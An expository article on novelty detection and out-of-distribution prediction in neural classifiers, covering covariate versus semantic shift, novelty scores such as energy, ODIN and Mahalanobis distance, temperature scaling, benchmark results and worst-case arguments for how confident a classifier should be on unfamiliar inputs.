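# Novelty Detection and Out-of-Distribution Prediction in Classifiers That Must Output a Label

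## Rejecting an unfamiliar input and labelling it are different tasks

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into species or emails into spam and ordinary mail. Most classifiers in current use are neural networks, which learn the categories from training data, a large set of examples with the correct answers attached. The developers choose the categories before training starts, and this closed list is called a fixed label set. For every later input, the network outputs a probability for each category on the list, and these probabilities must add up to one, so it cannot output "none of these".

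Developers usually test a classifier on inputs from the same source as its training data, but inputs in real use often come from elsewhere, such as another hospital's scanner or a camera at night. Researchers handle such inputs in two ways. Novelty detection, which much recent work calls out-of-distribution detection, decides whether an input is unlike the training data, usually in order to reject it. Out-of-distribution prediction gives the input the best available label, along with a confidence, which is the estimated probability that the label is right.

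Suppose a classifier must label every photograph "cat" or "dog", and its training photographs show twenty breeds of dog. A new photograph of a beagle, one of those breeds, is a familiar input, from the same distribution as the training data. A photograph of a dog of some other breed is an unfamiliar input with a valid label, since "dog" is still correct. A photograph of a pizza is a new-class input, whose correct label is not in the label set. Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, use nearly the same example and leave the pizza out of their study because neither label applies to it.

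For each photograph, we can ask whether it is unlike the training data, which label fits best, and how likely that label is to be right. The beagle resembles the training data, and "dog" is very likely to be right. The unseen breed is unlike the training data, but "dog" is still fairly likely to be right. The pizza is also unlike the training data, and no label can be right. A novelty detector therefore flags both the unseen breed and the pizza, although only the breed has a correct label available.

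A familiar input can also be hard to label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, studied photographs from ImageNet that contain objects from several of its thousand categories. Networks trained on ImageNet were much less certain about how to label these pictures than the rest, although the pictures came from the distribution the networks had learned. The researchers then used label uncertainty to tell these pictures from pictures of classes absent from training. Given a random picture of each kind, this method ranked the two correctly only about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

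### Two kinds of shift under one name

The unseen breed is a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between training and use, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The pizza is a case of semantic shift, in which inputs come from classes missing from the label set. Some cases are hard to place. Hodge et al. mention a Chinese traffic sign seen by a detector built for Europe, and whether it counts as a new class depends on whether it has a European counterpart.

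Covariate shift and new classes both change the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so both are literally "out of distribution". Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, and want models that generalise under covariate shift and reject new classes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, focus the detection task on new classes and hold that a model "should not make any prediction" on them. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detector built from several classifiers, counts covariate-shifted inputs as *in*-distribution because the classifier should be able to label them.

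Medical imaging research also uses "out-of-distribution" in the opposite way, for inputs that have a correct label. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only photographs without rulers, ink marks or colour charts. They then treated photographs with ink marks as out-of-distribution inputs for a detector to find, although a lesion beside an ink mark is still either malignant or benign. They argue for detecting these photographs because the marks make the classifier less accurate and are not in the hospital's records, so they can only be detected from the image itself.

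Li and colleagues lean toward the opposite view for mild shifts. Engineers design networks, and add distorted copies of images during training, so that noise or a change of scanner does not alter the output. A detector that looks for signs of such a change in the same output works against that design. Neither position holds for every classifier. The choice depends on how often the classifier still labels shifted inputs correctly, which a verdict of "unfamiliar" does not indicate.

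### Familiar or unfamiliar, right or wrong

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the classifier can label it correctly or incorrectly, which gives four cases. The table shows what happens in each if a novelty detector works perfectly and the system rejects every input the detector flags.

| | The classifier's label is right | The classifier's label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Accepted, and rightly so | Accepted: the error gets through |
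| **Unfamiliar input** | Rejected: a good answer is lost | Rejected: the detector has caught an error |

Inputs from new classes always fall in the bottom right cell. Dogs of unseen breeds fall in both bottom cells, in proportions that depend on how well the classifier generalises.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 900 are familiar, 60 show unseen breeds, and 40 show pizzas and other new classes. The classifier is right on 95% of the familiar photographs and 80% of the unseen breeds, and wrong on all the new classes, so it makes 45 + 12 + 40 = 97 errors. A perfect novelty detector rejects the 100 unfamiliar photographs, which removes 52 errors but also discards 48 correct answers. The 45 errors on familiar photographs remain. Without the new classes, the detector would remove only 12 errors and still discard 48 correct answers. A better detector could not change these figures,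 because this one already identifies every unfamiliar photograph correctly.

*TrustLoRA* (2025), a paper on adapting classifiers to shifted data, distinguishes three goals. Misclassification detection rejects wrong labels among the known classes, out-of-distribution detection separates inputs in known classes from inputs in new ones, and failure detection accepts an input only if its class is known and its predicted label is correct. Covariate shift changes how the known classes look, which makes them harder for networks to distinguish from new ones.

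### Early work on rejection and novelty

Work on rejection began with inputs that a classifier was likely to mislabel. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters blurred by worn type or electrical noise, and sought the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the general relation between the two rates. The resulting rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely label falls below a threshold. The rule assumes that the probabilities are correct, and it can reject a familiar character that is too smudged to read.

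Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, addressed an industrial problem, which was that nobody could show that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use. He identified input that differs significantly from the training data as an important source of error, proposed a way to measure the difference, and tested it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines carrying several fluids at once. Bishop treated novelty as a reason to distrust the network's probabilities, which ties detecting novelty to the question of whether the answer is right.

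*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested whether one score, the highest probability that the network gives to any label, could detect both errors and inputs from other distributions. Low scores pointed to both. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the 2016 paper coined the name "out-of-distribution detection". The unfamiliar test inputs in the 2016 paper included some that fit none of the classifier's labels and some that still fit one. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, they were posts on subjects missing from the label set. For a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, they included reviews of other products, which are still positive or negative.

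### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifying network produces one raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function turns these into probabilities. If the logits are z₁ to z_K for K labels, the probability of label k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The network outputs the label with the largest logit, and its confidence is the softmax probability of that label. Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. With two labels whose logits are 3 apart, it is e³/(e³ + 1), or 95%. Because the exponential grows fast, modest gaps give high confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that recognised handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Confidence also can't fall below 1/K, where K is the number of labels, so a cat-or-dog classifier is at least 50% confident in its label for a photo of a pizza.

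A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration depends on the distribution of inputs, so the same network can be calibrated on familiar breeds and badly overconfident on others. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the large networks of that time were overconfident even on familiar data, whereas a small network of an older design was close to calibrated. Overconfidence is still widely reported in 2026.

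Three measures compare probabilities with outcomes, and lower is better for all of them. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. If the network is 95% confident and right, the loss is 0.05. If it is 95% confident and wrong, the correct label has a probability of at most 5% and the loss is at least 3.0. At 99.9% confidence in a wrong label, the loss is at least 6.9, and it has no upper limit. The Brier score, in the form Li and Hoiem use, is the average of (1 − p)², so each prediction contributes at most 1 before averaging. They report its square root.

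Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If 60 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and 54 are right, while another 40 have an average confidence of 70% and 28 are right, the gaps are 5 points and 0, and the ECE is 3%. A classifier can have a low ECE without being able to tell the classes apart. For example, a cat-or-dog classifier that answers "dog" with 50% confidence every time has an ECE of zero on a set that is half dogs.

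Other measures, such as AUROC, depend only on ranking. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of another, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Reports of AUROC need to name the two kinds, because the same score can be used to tell right labels from wrong ones or familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence score had an AUROC of 0.93 for telling right labels from wrong ones and 0.95 for telling CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of scenes. For a network trained to tag parts of speech in newspaper text, the same score had an AUROC of only 0.61 for telling newspaper text from blog posts.

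The false positive rate at 95% true positives is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported reducing this rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. Such figures depend heavily on the test. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested fourteen networks with ImageNet as the familiar data, and the rate averaged more than 60% for scores computed from the logits.

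### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for overconfidence divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax. With T = 2, the two logits that were 3 apart are 1.5 apart, and confidence falls from 95% to 82%. As T grows, confidence falls towards 1/K, while a T below 1 raises confidence. The largest logit stays the largest at any temperature, so the label never changes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that this is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the label, and that raising the temperature always raises the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, a standard measure of how spread out they are.

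To fit the temperature, developers hold out labelled examples from the same distribution as the training data. They run the trained network on them once, store the logits, and choose the T that gives the lowest NLL. This works because the average NLL is lowest when the network's confidence matches its accuracy. In the example, where the gap is 3, a right answer has an NLL of 0.05 at T = 1 and 0.20 at T = 2, while a wrong one has 3.05 and 1.70. T = 2 therefore gives a lower average NLL than T = 1 if the network is right on less than about 90% of such inputs. It is the best temperature if the network is right on 82% of them, which is its confidence at T = 2.

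The best T is easy to find because NLL is a convex function of 1/T with a single lowest point, provided the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets none wrong, the fit pushes T towards zero and confidence towards 100%, which is a real danger when the held-out set is small. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 to prevent this. On CIFAR-100, a hundred-class version of the same picture set, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting T alone. They knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to a test of probability forecasts that the statistician David Cox published in 1958, and in 2026 still call it the most popular method for calibrating classifiers.

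Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the later inputs come from the same distribution. Suppose the fit on familiar photographs gives T = 2, and a dog of an unseen breed also produces logits 3 apart, so the network's confidence is again 82%. If the network is right on only 70% of such dogs, calibrating its confidence on them requires a temperature of 3/ln(0.7/0.3), about 3.5, which could not have been estimated from the held-out photographs.

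## How novelty is measured and what the scores pick up

To treat an unseen breed differently from a familiar one, a system must first detect that the photograph is unusual. Most detectors use a novelty score, a number that estimates how unlike the training data an input is. The developers choose a threshold, and the detector flags every input whose score falls on the side that indicates novelty. The table lists seven common scores. In the formulas, z_k is the logit of label k, p_k is its softmax probability, and f is the input's features, the list of numbers the network computes just before the logits.

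| Score | Formula | Computed from | A high value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max_k p_k | The logits | A familiar input |
| Maximum logit | max_k z_k | The logits | A familiar input |
| Energy | −log Σ_k exp(z_k) | The logits | An unfamiliar input |
| ODIN | max_k p_k at temperature 1,000 | The logits of a slightly altered input | A familiar input |
| Mahalanobis distance | min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ_c) | The features, each class's mean μ_c and a covariance matrix C | An unfamiliar input |
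| Distance to the k-th nearest training example | ‖f − f_(k)‖ | The features and a stored bank of training features | An unfamiliar input |
| Likelihood | log p(x) | The input x and a generative model | A familiar input |

### Scores from the logits

Maximum softmax probability is the classifier's confidence. If a cat-or-dog classifier gives one photograph logits of 8 and 5 and another logits of 3 and 0, its confidence is 95% for both, because the gap between the logits is 3 in each case. The maximum logit is 8 for the first and 3 for the second, and the energy is −8.05 and −3.05. Networks often produce smaller logits for inputs unlike their training data, so the maximum logit and the energy can flag the second photograph even though the confidence is the same for both. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit plus the energy, so adding the same amount to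 every logit leaves it unchanged.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) explain in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that confidence also works less well as a novelty score when many classes look alike. If two similar breeds both get a logit of 12, confidence is at most 50%, although the photograph may be familiar, while the maximum logit is still 12. In 2019 experiments they cite, the maximum logit beat confidence by more than 0.10 AUROC on some large datasets, but by little on CIFAR-10.

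*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced ODIN in 2017. According to *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020), one of its two steps is to divide the logits by a very large temperature, typically 1,000. Every probability is then close to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, so the probabilities are useless as confidences. The score is approximately 1/K + (z_max − z̄)/(1,000K), where z_max is the largest logit and z̄ the average one, so ODIN ranks inputs by how far the largest logit is above the average.

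ODIN's other step alters the input before scoring it, moving each pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score S. The altered input is x + ε · sign(∇S(x)). This tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. The original method chose ε for each unfamiliar dataset by testing 21 values on images from that dataset and keeping the best. Developers of a real system would rarely have such images. Hsu and colleagues chose ε using only familiar images.

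### Scores from the features

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class mean, relative to how much the training features vary in each direction. Suppose features within a class have a standard deviation of 2 along one direction and 0.1 along another. An input one unit from the mean has a squared distance of 0.25 if it differs along the first direction and 100 if it differs along the second. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, first scale every feature vector to the same length, a 2025 refinement called Mahalanobis++.

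The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input's features to the k-th closest of the stored training features. It makes no assumption about the shape of a class. Using the k-th closest rather than the closest keeps one odd training example from making every input near it look familiar. Distance scores like this one can flag an input that the classifier labels with near-certainty. For example, a photograph of a pizza may differ from all cats and dogs in a way that doesn't affect a cat-dog classifier's two logits.

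### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues argue that scores computed from a trained classifier cannot reliably show whether an input comes from a different distribution, because training only encourages a network to learn features that help separate its own classes. They trained a small network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) until it was 95% accurate, then tested it on dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance.

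A network that separates a thousand classes has to learn far more features than one that separates three. To test whether these features are enough to detect unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images: ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the thousand classes), Textures (surface patterns) and iNaturalist (wild species). For each set they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do. The oracle still made errors on held-out images from the harder sets. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible for any detector that uses the features, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate the images better. Still, the oracle gives a reasonable estimate of what the features leave out.

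Much of the error of Mahalanobis distance came from counting every direction in the feature space, although only a few directions separate a given new class from the familiar ones. Li and colleagues kept between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best for each unfamiliar set, and the AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly all the gap to the oracle. But the best directions for one set did not carry over to others. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

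Lee and Kang found the same problem in detectors that learn from examples of unfamiliar data. They fitted a linear detector to the features of eleven ImageNet networks and tested it on new images from the same unfamiliar dataset, where its AUROC averaged 0.989. When they fitted it on four other unfamiliar datasets instead, the average fell to 0.917, and the share of unfamiliar images that passed at the usual threshold rose from 5% to 35%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.747. The 0.989 average suggests that the features of large networks usually contain the information a detector needs, but nobody can tell which part of it to use before the unfamiliar inputs arrive. Tuning a single constant on one designated dataset caused no such drop.

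### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Scores from the logits have a further weakness, which a formula in Hsu and colleagues' paper makes clear. Let d stand for "this input comes from the training distribution". A classifier trained only on familiar inputs estimates the probability of each label y on the assumption that d is true:

p(y | d, x) = p(y, d | x) / p(d | x).

Suppose an odd photograph has a 10% chance of coming from the training distribution and a 9% chance of both coming from it and showing a dog. The classifier's confidence in "dog" is then 0.09/0.10, or 90%. A novelty detector needs the 10%, which can't be recovered from the 90% alone.

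Uncertainty about an image's label therefore doesn't always match uncertainty about its source. A familiar image can fit several labels, as with ImageNet pictures that contain objects from several classes, and an image from a new class can get a confident label. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it images of dogs. It labelled many of them "truck" with the same range of confidence as it had for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. For networks trained on ImageNet, all the logit-based scores they tried did about as well as guessing on the striped patterns in Textures.

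Li and colleagues measured false positive rates on fourteen networks and found that unfamiliar images often pass as familiar. With maximum softmax probability, 66.5% of unfamiliar images passed at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images. The rate was 83% for an 18-layer network on ImageNet-OOD, and 45% on iNaturalist for the largest version of DINOv2, a model that learned its features without labels from a huge image collection.

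Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to label whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate. They then gave it sentence pairs from SNLI, which come from image captions, and from QNLI, which come from questions about Wikipedia articles. At the usual threshold, where an uninformative score would pass 95% of pairs, 95% to 96% of the SNLI pairs and 83% to 88% of the QNLI pairs passed, depending on the score.

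This is a clear failure to detect a change of source, but only weak evidence that BART's confidence was misplaced. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so its pairs are unfamiliar inputs with valid labels, and many of the confident answers may have been right. The false positive rate counts a confident answer on SNLI as an error even when it is correct.

### Why a better density model can be a worse detector

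A generative model does not need labels. It learns the distribution of the training inputs and gives any input x a density p(x), so the obvious detector flags inputs with low density. This can fail badly, as shown by earlier results for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) list these results in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.091, which means the model gave a house number a higher likelihood than a CIFAR-10 image about nine times in ten.

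Li and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. The odds that x comes from some other distribution are proportional to p(x | other)/p(x | familiar), and a model of the familiar data gives only the denominator. In their example, each input is a single number, and the familiar data, the unfamiliar data and the generative model all have normal distributions with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 for the familiar data, 2 for the unfamiliar data, and an adjustable μ for the model.

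The model fits the familiar numbers best when μ = 0. A detector based on this model flags numbers far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. It loses accuracy by flagging familiar numbers such as −2, although unfamiliar numbers are almost never that low. If μ is a very large negative value, the model fits the familiar numbers very poorly. But its density then falls steadily as the numbers increase, across all the numbers that occur, so the detector flags the larger ones. That is the ideal rule for this pair of distributions, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

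The improvement depends on the unfamiliar numbers being larger. If their mean were −2 instead, the distorted model would have an AUROC of 0.08, while the accurate one would stay at 0.86. A less accurate density model is a better detector only when its errors happen to help separate the novel inputs it receives from the familiar ones.

The same conflict appeared in real features. Li and colleagues modelled each ImageNet class as a normal distribution in feature space, which is the model behind Mahalanobis distance, then changed the covariance matrix in steps towards one that treats every direction alike. With each step, the model fitted familiar images less well, but its AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD rose. A large diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed on Textures, because it could often reconstruct texture images accurately from noisy copies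 despite never having trained on them.

Density also depends on how finely a model divides the data. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures the frequency of each breed therefore treats every dog as far more unusual than any cat, which doesn't help it detect inputs that are neither, such as pizzas.

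Some detectors check whether an input is typical, meaning that it resembles random samples from the model, rather than whether its density is high. In a normal distribution with d independent dimensions and standard deviation 1, nearly all samples lie about √d from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. A point at the centre therefore has high density but is not typical. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which property is checked, since the same point looks entirely typical if we check the average of its coordinates. In results listed by Barkley and colleagues, a typicality test had an AUROC of 0.870 for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers, but only 0.548 for telling it from CIFAR-100, whose images are much more like CIFAR-10's.

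### How well the scores work on benchmarks

Researchers usually divide new classes into near ones, which resemble the familiar classes, and far ones. Lee and Kang tested eleven ImageNet networks on two near and three far datasets. The table gives averages over the networks. Its last two columns show how many new-class images are accepted as familiar when 95% of familiar images are. VarRatio, Lee and Kang's own score, divides the distance to the nearest class mean by the variance of the distances to all the class means.

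| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Near images that pass | Far images that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.77 | 0.85 | 73% | 54% |
| Maximum logit | 0.76 | 0.84 | 71% | 50% |
| Energy | 0.72 | 0.79 | 73% | 57% |
| k-th nearest training example | 0.76 | 0.90 | 77% | 44% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.80 | 0.92 | 64% | 34% |
| VarRatio | 0.82 | 0.94 | 60% | 29% |

Detectors do well on far classes, especially when they use the features, but even the best score in the table misses most near-class images. The averages also hide large differences between networks. The energy score's AUROC over all five datasets ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across networks.

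ODIN is missing from that comparison. *COOkeD* and other papers take many of their baseline figures from the leaderboard of OpenOOD, a shared benchmark that usually uses a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. For that network, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an AUROC on far classes of 0.895 for both ODIN and energy, 0.852 for maximum softmax probability and only 0.743 for the original Mahalanobis distance. It also gives a false positive rate of 43% for maximum softmax probability on iNaturalist, whereas Li and colleagues measured 70% with a 50-layer ResNet, so these rates evidently depend a good deal on the details of the test.

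The strongest leaderboard entries that *COOkeD* lists for this network do better. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing a score, has an AUROC of 0.81 on near classes and 0.97 on far ones. CombOOD has 0.95 on near classes, far above any other method, but *COOkeD* leaves it out of the wider tests because CombOOD's implementation had problems.

Large pretrained models have brought bigger gains on near classes. Barkley and colleagues took DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2, and without training it further or using labels, fitted a single mean and covariance matrix to its features for familiar images. They used Mahalanobis distance as the score. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, the AUROC on the two near datasets rose from 0.71 and 0.70 with the smallest version of the model to 0.87 and 0.91 with the largest. The choice of detector also mattered less as the models grew,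 with the average gap between Mahalanobis distance and a more elaborate detector falling from 0.093 to 0.005.

The pattern was similar for text. Mahalanobis distance separated the kinds of request a virtual assistant can handle from other requests with an AUROC of 0.79 using features from BERT, a 2018 language model, and 0.90 using features from the much larger Qwen3-4B.

These gains fit Li and colleagues' argument, since training on a vast collection can teach a model differences that a cat-or-dog classifier would not learn. They also mean that a new class may be unfamiliar to the classifier but not to the model that supplies its features. In Li and colleagues' tests, networks pretrained on the larger image collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, their oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD,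 and the best real detector did much worse than the oracle.

Detection can remain weak when all the images come from one narrow field. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), four standard scores each had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.67 for a network trained on food pictures and tested on unfamiliar food pictures. On satellite images, the same four scores had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.90.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many more scores on two types of network and four image datasets, and no score was best in every case. They conclude that the learned features matter more than the formula applied to them. With both types of network, scores based on softmax probabilities were best at finding wrong labels on familiar images, which is the task that calls for measuring doubt about the label.

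## How confident a classifier should be on an unfamiliar input

A novelty score can show that a photograph is unlike the training data, but a classifier that must label it anyway also has to decide how far to lower its confidence. The right amount depends on what we assume about the correct labels of unfamiliar inputs. If every label is equally likely, the classifier should spread its probability evenly over them. If the classifier's label is usually still correct, a small reduction is enough.

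Both answers rely on scoring rules, which compare reported probabilities with outcomes. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) gives the standard definition. A rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. NLL, or the log score, and the usual Brier score, which sums the squared errors over all labels, are both strictly proper. The shorter version of the Brier score that Li and Hoiem use, (1 − p)², is proper only with two labels, so this section uses the usual one.

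### The worst case

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) and *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) derive how confident a classifier should be in the worst case. They use the result to motivate SNGP, a network whose confidence falls with distance from the training data. Both papers divide all possible inputs into a training domain and everything outside it. The classifier can learn the label probabilities inside the domain from the training data, but it learns nothing about those outside. In the resulting game, the classifier first assigns probabilities for every input, and an adversary then chooses the true label probabilities outside the domain to make the classifier's expected score as bad as possible.

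Suppose there are four labels and the classifier gives them probabilities q₁ to q₄. Under the log score, the loss is −ln q_j if label j is correct, so the adversary picks the label with the smallest probability. Four probabilities that add up to one cannot all exceed 1/4, so the worst-case loss is at least ln 4, or about 1.39. Only the uniform distribution, with 1/4 for each label, achieves this minimum. A classifier that gives one label 94% and the others 2% each risks a loss of −ln 0.02, or about 3.91. Choosing the label at random doesn't help the adversary, because the expected loss is then an average of the losses for the separate labels.

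The argument for the Brier score is similar. With K labels, the loss when label j is correct is

(1 − q_j)² + Σ_{k≠j} q_k² = 1 − 2q_j + Σ_k q_k².

The adversary again picks the label with the smallest q_j, which is at most 1/K. The sum of the squared probabilities is at least 1/K, with equality only when all the probabilities are equal. The worst loss is therefore at least 1 − 1/K, or 0.75 for four labels, and only the uniform distribution achieves this minimum. The 94% classifier's worst loss is 1.84.

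Both results are cases of a theorem in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004). Under broad conditions, the prediction with the best worst-case score is the highest-entropy distribution among those the adversary may choose, with entropy defined by the scoring rule. If the adversary may choose any distribution, the best prediction is uniform. Liu and colleagues use the theorem to extend their result to a family of strictly proper scores. The result does not hold for ECE, which is not strictly proper and can have infinitely many best predictions.

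### The mixture formula

Liu and colleagues combine the answers for inputs inside and outside the domain in one formula:

p(y | x) = p(y | x, familiar) · P(familiar) + (1/K) · P(unfamiliar).

Suppose a network choosing among four labels gives its top label 94% and the others 2% each, and a photograph has a 30% chance of being familiar. The top label then gets 0.3 × 0.94 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.457, or about 46%, and each of the others gets 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.181, or about 18%. The formula shrinks every network probability by the same factor and adds the same amount to each, so the top label remains the most probable.

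The proof does not quite justify using the formula this way. In the appendix to the 2020 paper, every input lies either inside the domain or outside it, and P(familiar) is the share of all inputs that lie inside. The average loss splits into two parts, and the best strategy uses the learned prediction for inputs inside the domain and the uniform distribution for those outside. That strategy requires knowing whether each input is inside, and it would give a photograph 94% or 25%, not 46%. Liu and colleagues say they aimed to show that a good solution must take the domain probability into account, not to provide a practical algorithm.

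Grünwald and Dawid's theorem covers a classifier that is unsure whether a photograph is familiar. In the example, the adversary controls 70% of the probability and the learned prediction fixes the rest, so the top label's true probability is at least 0.3 × 0.94, or 28.2%. The most even distribution the adversary can reach gives the top label 28.2% and the other three labels 23.9% each, so the confidence that minimizes the worst-case loss is about 28%. Reporting this distribution gives an expected log loss of at most 1.384, compared with 1.386 for the uniform distribution and 1.448 for the mixture. If an adversary really chose the labels of unfamiliar inputs, reporting the mixture's 46% would be worse than ignoring the photograph.

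The mixture is the right answer under a different assumption, which Meinke and Hein (2019) state in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*. They average the label probabilities for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, weighted by how likely the input is to be of each kind. For unfamiliar inputs they set each of the K labels' probabilities to 1/K, because such inputs typically have nothing to do with the task. So 46% is correct on average if the four labels are equally common among unfamiliar inputs.

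The weight also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Meinke and Hein estimate each input's density under two models, one fitted to the familiar images and the other to a broad collection of other images. In their experiments, they assume an input is equally likely to come from either source before they see it. Suppose this gives our photograph its 30% chance of being familiar. If only one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, the same two densities give it a 98% chance, and the mixture's confidence rises from 46% to 92%.

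Some training methods lead to the same formula. Outlier Exposure, for example, trains a classifier to give uniform probabilities on a collection of unrelated images. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the ideal classifier under this kind of training outputs the mixture, where "unfamiliar" means "from that collection of unrelated images".

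### When the adversary is unrealistic

In a footnote, Liu and colleagues say the uniform answer assumes that an adversary chooses the truth outside the training data and that the classes are semantically distinct, so that a wrong label matters. Their example is a cancer prognosis model, where the adversary would choose a different type of cancer that needs completely different treatment.

A pickup truck shown to a CIFAR-10 network breaks both assumptions. CIFAR-10 has a "truck" class but contains no pickup trucks, which are a class in CIFAR-100. A network that answers "truck" is close to the truth, and no adversary is trying to make it wrong, yet a uniform prediction gives "truck" a probability of 10%, the same as "frog". Liu and colleagues call their strategy conservative and accept that a non-uniform prediction makes sense here, but they leave such cases out of their analysis.

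The derivation also assumes that the true probabilities of the K labels add up to one, so one of the labels is correct. Many new-class inputs break this assumption. Two examples from the same paper are photographs without digits shown to a digit classifier and off-topic questions put to a weather chatbot. No label is correct for these inputs, so neither score applies, and giving them uniform probabilities is a convention. A dog of an unseen breed has a correct label, but an adversary is a poor model of this case because a cat-or-dog classifier will label most such dogs correctly. The worst-case argument is strongest when an input has a correct label but the learned cues may mislead the classifier, as with scans from a hospital where the same shadow usually indicates a different disease.

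Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, restrict the adversary instead of removing it, letting it choose only label probabilities that reproduce certain averages measured on the training data. Under the log score, the classifier's best reply is to multiply its raw scores by p_train(x)/p_use(x), the density of the input in training divided by its density in use, before the softmax. This acts as a separate temperature for each input, which is 2 if the input is twice as common in use as in training.

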